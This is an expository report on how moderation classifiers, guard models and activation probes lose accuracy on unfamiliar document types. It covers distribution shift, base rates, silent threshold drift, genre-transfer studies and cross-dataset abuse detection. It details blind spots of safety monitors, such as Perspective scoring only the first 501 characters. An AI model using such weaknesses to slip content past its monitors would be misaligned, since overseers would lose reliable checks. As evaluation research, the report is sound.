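# How Moderation and Harm Classifiers Perform on Unfamiliar Document Types

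## The classifiers, the document types and the kinds of shift

Moderation and harm classifiers are programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, or into finer categories such as threats, hate speech and instructions for crimes. Websites run them on user comments, chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and language model developers use them to clean training data. Most were trained on short texts such as tweets, forum comments and single chat prompts. People now also run them on novels, newspaper archives, long files, retrieved web pages and the logs of software agents. Each of these is a document type, a kind of text with its own form and purpose, which linguists call a genre. A classifier that is accurate on one type may not be accurate on another.

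The sentence "I will kill you tonight" could appear in a man's message to his former wife, in a crime novel as dialogue, in a court record as evidence, and in a newspaper report that quotes the court record. A classifier meant to catch threats against real people should flag only the message, because the novelist, the clerk and the reporter threaten nobody. A classifier meant to keep violent material out of a reading app for small children should flag all four texts. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use almost the same example in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. Under their rules, "I will kill you" counts as violence, but they concede that it may be acceptable in fiction.

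### Four systems

Comment moderation classifiers are the oldest of the systems discussed here. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores text between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rude or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. The service started in 2017 and, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, will stay active until December 31, 2026.

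A typical training set for such a classifier is *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that crowd workers marked for personal attacks. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, report that Jigsaw trained its model on 38 million labelled records, drawn from texts that clients had sent to Perspective. Jigsaw had first trained the model on a mixture of general web text and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, typically from online forums.

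In use, Perspective receives only a short text, with no information about its author, its target or the surrounding conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it scores only the first 501 characters, so the score for a whole chapter reflects only its opening paragraph. Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention this limit. Researchers have still used the tool beyond comment sections. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 29 used Perspective to filter the training data of language models.

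A guard model is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to label the inputs or outputs of another model as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is typical. Its prompt, which *DynaGuard* (2025) reproduces, lists the forbidden categories and then gives a conversation. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the label is "unsafe", lists the violated categories on the second. WildGuard, as *ExpGuard* (2026) describes it, separately detects malicious requests, unsafe answers and refusals, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) also labels the request and the response separately. The training examples are mostly chat requests, with or without answers, but in use a request may contain a pasted contract or a forty-page report.

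OpenAI's moderation service falls between a comment classifier and a guard model. Markov and colleagues started from a GPT model and replaced its text output with eight small scoring units, one per category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists public, licensed, user-provided and synthetic material as the training data for the current version. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, moderation of a chatbot's traffic also covers the arguments and outputs of tool calls (OpenAI), so the service already has to score agent logs.

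A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. These are the numbers the model computes at each layer while it processes a text. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers train probes on activations recorded while the model processes labelled texts, often short prompts. Once deployed, a probe monitors whatever text the model is processing. Guard models lack access to activations; the four that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) evaluates had only the raw text. Activations also carry information about style and format, though, and a probe could learn to rely on that information.

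This report also covers refusals, although no separate program produces them. Developers train chat models on example requests and suitable answers so that the models themselves decline harmful requests. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) treats separate guardrails as an additional line of defence behind this training. Refusing a harmless request corresponds to a false alarm, and complying with a harmful one corresponds to a miss. But an evaluator normally sees only the answer, without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust. OpenAI also warns that a moderation system may flag a refusal because the refusal discusses the harmful content that the model declined to provide.

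### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift means any difference between the data developers used to train or tune a classifier and the data it later classifies. Three kinds matter here, and they need different fixes. In what follows, *x* is a text together with the context that a moderator may consider, and *y* is its correct label. The context has to be part of *x*. If *x* were only the sentence "I will kill you tonight", its correct label would differ between the message and the novel under the same rules, and no classifier given only the sentence could get both right.

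In covariate shift, the texts change, so P(*x*) changes, while the correct label for any given text, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Markov and colleagues found an example in their own model, which gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" character. They suspected this happened because many of their hateful training examples came from academic datasets made up only of short tweets. The error may do little damage on tweets, but it would cause false alarms in a technical manual, where "#" marks a heading or a comment in code.

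Another of their tests suggests why changes of document type are risky. They deleted words from training examples one at a time until the model's score fell below 0.8. The average example shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the model had mostly learned the right words. But if the model reaches the same verdict from 16 characters, that verdict can hardly depend on whether the other 700 come from a threat or a court report.

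Base-rate shift is a change in P(*y*), the share of harmful items. For example, it occurs when a classifier is tuned on a forum where one comment in twenty is abusive and then run on an encyclopedia. Developers often create such a shift on purpose, because random sampling finds too few harmful texts. Markov and colleagues found that about 3.4% of texts sampled at random from OpenAI's traffic warranted any undesired-content label, but about 40% did when they used the current model to select promising candidates for labelling. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset in which half the items were toxic.

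Definition shift changes P(*y* | *x*) itself, because someone has redefined the category and the same text should now get a different label. Published definitions of violence differ a good deal. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects definitions from 17 safety taxonomies, including Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, whose violence category covers any language about physical actions intended to hurt or kill. All four versions of the opening example fit that definition. Llama Guard's category covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse violent crimes, and under that definition the novel, the court record and the news report are harmless.

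OpenAI's definition of violence has also changed. The taxonomy of Markov and colleagues exempted "neutral depictions of contextualized violence". The current guide defines the category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, with no such exemption, and OpenAI illustrates it with a still from a war film that scores above 0.8. Flagging a news report for violence is not obviously an error under this definition.

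Training on more text of the new type will not fix a definition shift if the labels still follow the old rules. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model* notes that current guardrails mostly rely on a list of violations fixed during training. Some newer guard models accept a different list when they are used. The Nemotron prompt, for example, has separate slots for a custom policy and a custom set of categories. Some cases fall outside every existing list. Of the 144 category definitions that Egal and Taskin could code reliably, 104 describe model output and none describes a user reporting that another person is hurting them. These systems can therefore only classify a child's account of abuse at home as prohibited content or leave it unflagged.

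Real comparisons usually mix the three. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) ran Perspective on news texts that human annotators had marked for civility. News differs from comments in style, incivility differs from toxicity, and the share of uncivil passages presumably differs too, so a low score would have at least three possible explanations. An experiment by Gervais and colleagues, which Hartmann and colleagues recount, comes closer to isolating the effect of the definition. It used tweets by members of the US Congress, a format much nearer to Perspective's training data, and compared the scores with human judgements of political incivility. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful texts found, and its maximum is 1.) Since the researchers tried all thresholds, a badly chosen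 one cannot explain the result. The mismatch between toxicity and incivility is the more likely explanation, though politicians' tweets may also differ from ordinary ones.

Dialect, language and date can vary independently of document type. A tweet can be in German or English, and a novel can date from 1890 or last year. Egal and Taskin point to Arabic-speaking children who mix dialect with English within a single chat. Slurs and coded insults also change from year to year on the same forum. A test that compares English tweets with German news reports changes both language and document type, so a drop in performance can't be attributed to either one alone.

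### Error rates and the share of harmful texts

Most of these classifiers give each text a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that the usual threshold for Perspective is between 0.5 and 0.7. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful texts that it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Neither rate gives the precision, which also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all texts that are harmful.

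Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, and runs on 100,000 forum comments, of which 5% are harmful. It catches 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful comments and wrongly flags 950 of the 95,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 4,500 / 5,450, or about 83%. Now suppose it runs on a million archived documents, of which 0.01% are harmful. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful documents and wrongly flags 9,999 of the rest, so its precision is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%. The classifier's error rates are the same in both places, but in the archive a reviewer would open, on average, more than a hundred flagged documents to find a harmful one. Markov and colleagues found similarly low rates of some harms in a sample of user prompts, where 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

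Changes in the base rate also upset calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence scores and how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Suppose this holds on an even mix of harmful and harmless texts. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones. Where only 5% of texts are harmful, the odds that a text with this score is harmful fall to 9 × 5 to 95, a probability of about 32%. Where 0.01% are harmful, the probability is below 0.1%.

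### Scores that move without anyone noticing

The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks texts, not on the threshold, so it is popular for comparing classifiers. For the same reason, it does not detect a badly placed threshold, which is a common failure.

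Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution, and the operator has set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. Now suppose the vocabulary of a new document type, perhaps crime novels, raises every score, harmful and harmless alike, by one standard deviation. The same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new harmless average, so about 9% of harmless texts exceed it. The AUC within the new type does not change, because raising every score by the same amount preserves the ranking.

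The table extends the example on the assumption that 5% of texts are harmful and that their scores follow a normal distribution of the same width, centered so that the miss rate starts at 10%. The last row covers a document type that lowers every score instead.

| | False positive rate | Miss rate | AUC | Share of all texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original document type | 1% | 10% | 0.995 | 5.5% | 83% |
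| All scores one standard deviation higher | 9% | 1% | 0.995 | 13.7% | 36% |
| All scores one standard deviation lower | 0.04% | 39% | 0.995 | 3.1% | 99% |

This is silent degradation, in which accuracy falls but the program reports no error and still returns scores in the usual range, so the drop goes unnoticed until someone checks the labels. Even a labelled test on the new document type would not reveal the problem if people looked only at the AUC. When scores rise, the operator sees more flags, although this could also mean that the new texts are worse. A fall in scores is worse, because reviewers who look only at flagged texts would find that 99% of the flags are now correct and might well conclude that the classifier had improved, when it was missing almost four times as many harmful texts as before.

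Nogara and colleagues found that a shift of this sort, in language, changed Perspective's toxicity scores. German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median score of 0.132, but the same tweets had a median of 0.012 after machine translation into English. The scores of Italian tweets barely changed when the researchers translated them the same way, which suggests that the drop was not simply due to translation softening the text. On average, four times as many tweets and users would face moderation in German as in English translation.

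Scores for the same documents can also change when the provider changes the model. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a changelog. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored an established collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. OpenAI does warn developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that rules based on its scores may need recalibration.

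## Tests of parsers, taggers and name recognisers on unfamiliar genres

Researchers have tested general language software on unfamiliar genres since at least the 1990s. This software includes taggers, which assign each word a part of speech; parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence; and name recognisers, which find the names of people, places and organisations. These tools do not detect harm, but tests of them isolate the effect of genre better than most tests of moderation classifiers do, because the annotators apply the same written rules to every genre. Moving between genres is therefore mostly covariate shift, whereas two abuse datasets usually also differ in how they define abuse.

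The separation isn't perfect. The mix of labels still changes between genres, since one may have many pronouns and another almost none. The rules also sometimes give no clear answer for a kind of text that their writers did not foresee.

### Grammars from the wrong genre

In an early experiment, reported in *The Domain Dependence of Parsing*, Sekine (1997) used the Brown Corpus, which contains samples of about 2,000 words from 15 genres of American English. He took four fiction and four non-fiction genres and built grammars from the rules in sentences that annotators had already analysed. For each genre he compared four grammars, each drawn from roughly 24 samples: one from the same genre, one from all eight genres, one from non-fiction and one from fiction.

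On press reports, the grammar drawn from press text recovered 66.6% of the phrases annotators had marked, and the grammar drawn from fiction recovered 62.2%. On romance stories, the romance grammar recovered 66.4% and the non-fiction grammar 62.4%. The grammar drawn from all eight genres was not the best for any of them. Even simple structures differ in frequency between genres. The most common rule in the romance stories was a noun phrase consisting of a single pronoun, which isn't among the five most common rules in the press reports.

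Sekine also varied the amount of training text. On press text, a grammar trained on 24 press samples did about as well as one trained on 92 non-fiction samples. A quarter of the non-fiction text was press reporting, so about 23 of the 92 samples came from the press, and the other 69 apparently added almost nothing. On romance text, a general fiction grammar matched the romance grammar with less than twice as much training text, because the fiction genres are similar in structure. Sekine's parser sometimes ran out of memory with large grammars, so the experiment may understate the value of extra data. Its scores are also far below those of later parsers.

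### Eight unusual genres

Training on many genres does not remove the problem. Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023), in *GENTLE*, trained language tools on GUM, a Georgetown University corpus of 12 genres, from news and fiction to Reddit posts and video blogs. They tested the tools on GUM's own test set and on GENTLE, a new collection of eight genres chosen to differ as much as possible from those in GUM. GUM and GENTLE follow the same annotation scheme.

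The table gives the main scores, out of 100. The tagging score is the share of words labelled with the right part of speech. The parsing score is the share of words attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation. The entity score is an F1 score for finding and classifying the people, places, objects and ideas that a text mentions. Coreference means working out which expressions refer to the same thing. The discourse score measures how well a parser recovers relations such as cause or evaluation between the parts of a text.

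| Test text | Tagging | Parsing | Entities | Coreference | Discourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUM, all 12 genres | 97.5 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 66.1 | 49.6 |
| GUM, news only | 97.9 | 87.5 | 68.6 | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| GENTLE, all 8 genres | 88.3 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 34.7 | 37.6 |
| Dictionary entries | 90.7 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Esports commentary | 95.9 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 43.6 | 29.3 |
| Legal documents | 89.7 | 74.0 | 63.9 | 33.1 | 51.5 |
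| Medical notes | 92.9 | 77.6 | 73.0 | 36.7 | 46.9 |
| Poetry | 91.5 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 30.9 |
| Mathematical proofs | 78.8 | 65.6 | 82.7 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| Syllabuses | 75.2 | 59.9 | 74.7 | 23.3 | 40.2 |
| Threat letters | 93.7 | 82.8 | 79.4 | 49.4 | 34.2 |

No genre was hardest for every task. Parsing was worst on syllabuses and proofs, because syllabuses consist largely of bulleted fragments and proofs are full of symbols. Yet the entity recogniser did better on proofs than on GUM itself, since most of the entities in a proof are variables, which are easy to find. It did worst on legal documents and dictionary entries, mostly because it misjudged where a phrase begins or ends. Discourse parsing was weakest on esports, dictionary entries and poetry, and strongest on legal documents. An operator who found that one tool worked on court filings would therefore have learned little about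 how well another tool would work on them.

Unfamiliar vocabulary explains only some of this. About 24% of the words in the proofs and syllabuses never occur in GUM. The figure is almost as high for medical notes, at 22%, yet the parser handled them better than poetry, which has only 11%. The threat letters, the kind of text a threat classifier is supposed to catch, were the easiest of the eight genres to parse. Their overall linguistic profile resembles that of the Reddit posts in GUM. But a parser can analyse "I will kill you tonight" correctly without indicating whether it is a threat.

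A second annotator labelled the openings of the documents, about a tenth of the corpus, to measure how hard the texts were for people. The annotator matched the official parse on 84.7% of the words in these passages, and the parser matched it on 76.2%. The gap varies widely by genre. On proofs the annotator scored 83.6% and the parser 50.7%, so the parser did badly on texts that were clear enough to people. On dictionary entries the annotator scored only 73.0% and the parser 59.0%, so part of the low score there reflects doubt about the right answer. Such doubt arises in legal citations, for example. In "410 U.S. 113", the citation for *Roe v. Wade*, one annotator treated the case number as the main word and the other chose the volume.

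The openings were also unrepresentative. The parser scored 81.1 on the openings of the syllabuses, against 59.9 on the complete texts. The comparison is not exact, because the parser had correct word boundaries for the openings but had to find them itself in the complete texts. Still, a reviewer who checked only the first 200 words or so could have missed much of the drop in score.

These figures come from GENTLE, which has only 17,797 words and punctuation marks in 26 documents. Each genre comes mostly from a single source, and there are only two syllabuses, both from GitHub. The drop in parsing scores across all eight genres is too large to be an accident of sampling, but the score for any one genre might change considerably with other documents.

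### Unfamiliar genres and hard genres

A low score on a new genre can mean that the genre was missing from the training data, or that it is hard for any system. Telling these apart requires comparing a tool trained without the genre with one trained on it. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022) provide figures for this comparison in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* They tested three widely used name recognisers on OntoNotes, a corpus of about two million words in which annotators marked 18 types of names and values. For each tool, the first line gives the F1 scores of the makers' distributed model, which was trained on all the genres, and the second gives the scores of the same kind of model after the researchers trained it on news only.

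| Tool and training text | News | Broadcast conversation | Telephone conversation | Weblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza, all genres | 90.4 | 88.4 | 76.7 | 81.2 |
| Stanza, news only | 89.2 | 78.6 | 67.2 | 76.0 |
| Spark NLP, all genres | 90.5 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| Spark NLP, news only | 89.5 | 78.8 | 63.1 | 75.6 |
| spaCy, all genres | 90.8 | 88.7 | 71.2 | 82.8 |
| spaCy, news only | 82.6 | 65.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 |

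The Stanza model trained on news scored 22 points lower on telephone calls than on news, but the Stanza model trained on all genres also scored almost 14 points lower on calls. Roughly 9.5 of the 22 points come from training without calls, and the rest from the difficulty of telephone speech. Broadcast conversation is barely harder than news for a tool trained on both, so nearly all of the loss of about 10 points comes from leaving it out of training. The spaCy figures are harder to interpret because that model also lost eight points on news, so something besides genre went wrong in the retraining. The models trained on all genres also had more text to learn from, which slightly inflates their scores.

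When Vajjala and Balasubramaniam used labelled text from the new genre to choose the training settings, scores on that genre stayed about the same or fell slightly.

Another of their experiments suggests one reason for the losses. They changed only the place names in the test set, replacing them with names generated for Ireland, and Stanza's F1 score for place names fell from 95.2 to 68.4. About three quarters of the place-name words in the original test set had also occurred in training, so the model had probably memorised many of them instead of recognising them from context. A model that relies on memorised names will miss more names in a new genre, because more of them will be new to it.

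The most systematic test of this sort comes from discourse parsing. Liu and Zeldes (2023), in *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?*, took eight genres of similar size from GUM and removed one at a time from the training data. They then tested the parser on the missing genre and compared its score with that of a parser trained on all eight. The score for relations fell most on how-to guides, from 54.6 to 44.8. It fell by 8 points on biographies and 4 on academic articles. It fell by only about a point each on interviews and Reddit posts, perhaps because similar genres remained in the training data, and rose by 2.2 points on news. Each figure is based on four test documents, so the small differences may be noise.

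Here too, a familiar genre could be harder than an unfamiliar one. The parser trained on every genre scored 43.7 on fiction, slightly lower than the 44.8 that the parser trained without how-to guides scored on those guides.

A parser trained without how-to guides makes errors on them because it tends to choose readings that are common in other genres. For example, "until" usually introduces a time in news, but in instructions it often introduces a condition, as in advice not to tell a joke until you are comfortable with it. Words such as "kill" and "bomb" could similarly mislead a moderation classifier if they mostly signal harm in its training data but mostly describe plot events in a novel.

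Liu and Zeldes also trained parsers on a separate corpus of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. One parser scored 76.5 for correctly grouping the parts of a text on other articles from the same corpus, 71.0 on the news in GUM and 65.3 on GUM as a whole. So some of the loss came from moving to different news, without any change of genre. Liu and Zeldes left the relation labels out of this comparison because the two corpora define them differently, and that difference would have looked like a failure to generalise.

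They then tested whether more genres help when the total amount of training text stays fixed. Two parsers, each trained on three different genres, scored 38.0 and 38.4 for relations on six other genres. A parser trained on all six training genres, with about half as much text from each, scored 40.0. In Sekine's experiment the grammar drawn from all eight genres was never the best, but this doesn't contradict the result, because he knew which genre he wanted to parse and could train on that genre or similar ones. For some kinds of fiction, the general fiction grammar even beat the grammar from the same genre. When the genre is unknown in advance, variety helps, though in this test by at most two points.

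### Results with large language models

Large language models might cope better, since their training text covers far more genres than any annotated corpus. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, gave several models five worked examples from newswire and asked them to parse sentences. They ran the English tests on newswire and on a mixture of dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and reviews, with 200 sentences from each. For comparison, they trained a conventional parser on the newswire.

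GPT-4's F1 score fell from 73.4 on newswire to 65.0 on the mixture, and the conventional parser's fell from 95.8 to 87.4. Both lost 8.4 points, although GPT-4 had presumably been trained on plenty of forum posts and legal text. The other genres may simply be harder, or the newswire examples in the prompt may have steered GPT-4 towards newswire structures. One can't tell which without a run that used examples from the new genres. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so its scores are a poor guide to how well current models parse.

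A newer paper, *Worth Their Weights?* (2026), compares discourse parsers built on small language models fine-tuned for the task. A parser built on an encoder, a model that represents text without generating any, scored 75.7 for grouping the parts of *Wall Street Journal* articles and 71.1 on GUM. One built on a generative model of about the same size, Gemma 3 1B, scored 65.9 and 55.9, a larger drop from the *Journal* articles to the mixed-genre corpus. These scores are for GUM as a whole, so they don't separate unfamiliar genres from hard ones.

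### Language identification in web data

Developers who turn web crawls into training data for language models usually run a language identifier early on, then discard or sort pages by its output. The correct labels should also stay fixed across genres, because a page in Yoruba is in Yoruba whether it is a sermon or a shop listing. But a crawl contains many pages that hardly look like prose, such as tables of product codes, lists of surnames and text with broken characters, and the identifier assigns a language to these too.

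Identifying small languages raises the same base-rate problem as detecting rare harms. If 100,000 of a crawl's billion pages are in a small language, an identifier that finds 95% of them and wrongly assigns 0.1% of all other pages to that language returns 95,000 correct pages and about a million wrong ones. A test on clean sentences, with equal numbers from every language, would not reveal this. If developers then ran a harm classifier on the returned pages, most of the pages would not be in that language.

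### An upper limit on the error in a new genre

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general result about classifiers trained on one kind of data, the source, and used on another, the target. Let *h* be a classifier with two possible outputs, such as harmful and harmless, and let H be the class of classifiers that it comes from, for example all linear classifiers over a fixed list of word counts. Then

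ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

The term on the left, ε_T(*h*), is the share of target texts that *h* labels wrongly, and ε_S(*h*) is the same share for source texts. A developer can measure the source error with an ordinary test set.

The divergence *d*(S, T) measures how differently the classifiers in H could behave on the two kinds of text. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source texts and at some rate on target texts. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair, and lies between 0 and 1. The divergence depends only on the texts and on H, not on labels.

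The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It is small if the source and target use the same labelling rules and some classifier in H does well on both. Definition shift makes it large. Suppose the source and target contain the same texts, but their labelling rules give opposite labels to 20% of them. Every classifier must then mislabel each of those texts in either the source or the target, so λ is at least 0.2 however much training data there is.

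The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier, *h\**. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. The full theorem adds a term for estimating the divergence from samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

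To estimate how far apart two genres are, Ben-David and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If it can't, the genres are hard for classifiers of that kind to distinguish. If it misclassifies only 5% of each, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8. The bound includes half of this estimate, 0.9, so it would allow an error rate of more than 90%.

Most genres are this easy to tell apart, and bullet points alone would distinguish many syllabuses from news reports. But a classifier that ignores bullet points may be just as accurate on syllabuses as on news. The bound has to hold for every classifier in H, including those that rely on the features that differ between the genres, so it is often very loose. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 0.4 and λ is 0.06, the bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 51%, and the true figure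 could be 6%. Even this guarantee is uncertain in practice, because the divergence is estimated with a trained classifier, and the estimate tends to be lower than the divergence the theorem requires.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon reviews, with linear classifiers that labelled each review positive or negative. Clothing reviews were the target, and reviews of other products were the sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The researchers therefore warn against reading their plotted bounds as estimates of the true error. The distances were more useful for ranking the sources, since more distant sources led to more errors on clothing. An operator could use such distances to decide which new document types to check first.

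The bound also weights all mistakes equally. In an archive where 0.01% of documents are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing has an error rate of only 0.01% but misses every harmful document. Even a tight bound on total error would give the operator no assurance about the miss rate.

The same theory may explain why Sekine's press grammar gained almost nothing from other non-fiction genres once it had enough press reports. Ben-David and colleagues derived a second bound, for training on a mixture of source and target examples, and worked out which weighting makes it smallest. With values close to those of the review experiment, the best weight for the source data drops to zero at about 3,130 labelled target examples and stays there, even if the supply of source data is unlimited. The theorem does not directly apply to grammars, but Sekine's result fits the same pattern.

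## Tests of abuse classifiers on other platforms' data

Hate speech and abuse researchers have run similar tests since about 2018, but without shared annotation rules. They train a classifier on one labelled dataset, such as tweets, and test it on others, such as Wikipedia discussions, news comments or forum posts. This is a held-out-source test because the classifier was not trained on any examples from the test dataset. The usual score is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, which gives a rare harmful class as much weight as a common harmless one.

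A classifier may score low on the new dataset because the platform has its own vocabulary and topics. It may also score low because the team that built the dataset used its own definition of abuse, its own annotators and its own method of finding abusive posts.

### The early record

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews the first cross-dataset studies. Gröndahl and colleagues tested two neural networks, one of which had beaten earlier models on six datasets. Both lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 when they moved from one Twitter hate speech dataset to another. Arango and colleagues took two leading models trained on the Waseem dataset of racist and sexist tweets and tested them on the Basile dataset of tweets about immigrants and women, where they lost around 30 points. Part of that loss reflects inflated scores on the Waseem dataset. One model's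 developers had extracted features from the training and test data together, and the other's had duplicated examples before splitting the data, so copies of a tweet could appear in both sets.

BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to a task by further training, did slightly better. Swamy and colleagues trained it on four datasets, known by the names of their lead authors (Waseem, Davidson, Founta and Zampieri), and found losses of 2 to 30 points.

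All four of those datasets consist of tweets, so a classifier can lose 30 points even when its training and test data come from the same platform. Wiegand and colleagues, by contrast, found that their classifiers transferred well among three datasets from different sources: the Kaggle dataset of Wikipedia comments, the Founta tweets and the Razavi dataset, which includes Usenet messages. F1 scores among these three were above 70 out of 100, while pairs involving any other dataset scored around 60 or less. They attributed the good transfer to a high share of explicit abuse and to less selective sampling.

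Selective sampling can distort a dataset badly. The Waseem dataset came from searches for slurs and terms about minorities, and for users who often wrote them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single author wrote 70% of its sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90% of its racist ones. A classifier could do well on such a dataset by recognising one person's style, which would be useless on other data.

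### From Wikipedia comments to tweets

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, tried to separate the effect of topic from the effect of how abuse is defined. They trained BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. About a tenth of these were toxic, by a definition close to Perspective's. They then ran the classifier on abusive, hateful and normal tweets from the Founta dataset, and on racist and sexist tweets from the Waseem dataset. "Abusive" is a broad class, much like "toxic" on Wikipedia, whereas the hateful, racist and sexist classes mostly cover attacks on particular groups.

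The classifier's macro-F1 on the tweets was about 0.90, as high as on Wikipedia's own test set. It found 94% of the abusive tweets (the paper's discussion gives 96%) but only 26% of the sexist ones. This gap doesn't show in the overall score because 72% of the harmful tweets were in the abusive class.

To measure the effect of topic, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used a program that sorts texts by vocabulary to divide the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics. They sorted the topics by hand into three categories: general conversation, profanity and identity groups, and Wikipedia business such as edits, sources and deletions. Wikipedia business made up 54% of the comments. They assigned each tweet to its closest topic. The table shows the share of tweets that the classifier labelled correctly. The last column gives this share after they removed the harmless comments about Wikipedia business from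 the training data.

| Class of tweet | All topics | General conversation | Profanity and identity groups | Wikipedia business | All topics, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 94% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| Hateful | 62% | 65% | 62% | 43% | 67% |
| Racist | 35% | 37% | 36% | 20% | 40% |
| Sexist | 26% | 29% | 26% | 17% | 30% |
| Normal | 96% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 97% |

Topic clearly matters, since the classifier did worst on harmful tweets whose vocabulary resembled discussion of Wikipedia business. But topic, at least as measured by a 20-topic model, can't explain the failure on sexism, because the gap between the classes hardly shrinks within a group of topics. In the general conversation group, for example, the classifier found 94% of the abusive tweets and 29% of the sexist ones.

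Removing the harmless comments about Wikipedia business improved the results for all five classes by one to five points and left the score on Wikipedia unchanged. Changing the ratio of toxic to normal comments reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and tripling the training data at a fixed ratio made no difference. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained the classifier only on comments about Wikipedia business, it labelled many normal tweets toxic, because nearly all the harmless text in its training data was about editing. An operator preparing to run a classifier on a new document type may therefore need harmless examples of that type at least as much as more examples of abuse.

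Even after the removal, the classifier missed 70% of the sexist tweets. One likely reason is the difference in definition. Another is that sexist tweets often lack swearing, which the classifier had apparently learned to detect. In one topic that consisted almost entirely of obscenities, it flagged at least 99% of the tweets from each harmful class, but also 74% of the few normal tweets.

### What predicts transfer

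In a much larger experiment, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner trained 1,698 classifiers with different algorithms, datasets and settings. According to the summary in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023), transfer depended on the model as well as the dataset. Transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and today's large language models, were the most likely to transfer well, probably because they had already processed so much other text. Fortuna and colleagues also trained a program to predict transfer from features of the datasets. They found that a classifier must first do well on its own dataset, and that inconsistent class definitions reduce transfer.

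However, good scores on data from the same source as the training data do not guarantee good scores on other data, as Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) show in *PEACE*. Their classifier, also called PEACE, has two extra components, trained to detect sentiment and aggression, which steer it towards emotionally loaded words. They trained and tested it on five datasets. The table gives the macro-F1 scores, with the training data in the rows and the test data in the columns. The Facebook comments are about migrants and LGBT people, and the mixed dataset comes from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube.

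| Trained on | Gab | Reddit | Wikipedia | Facebook | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Reddit | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Facebook | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mixed | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

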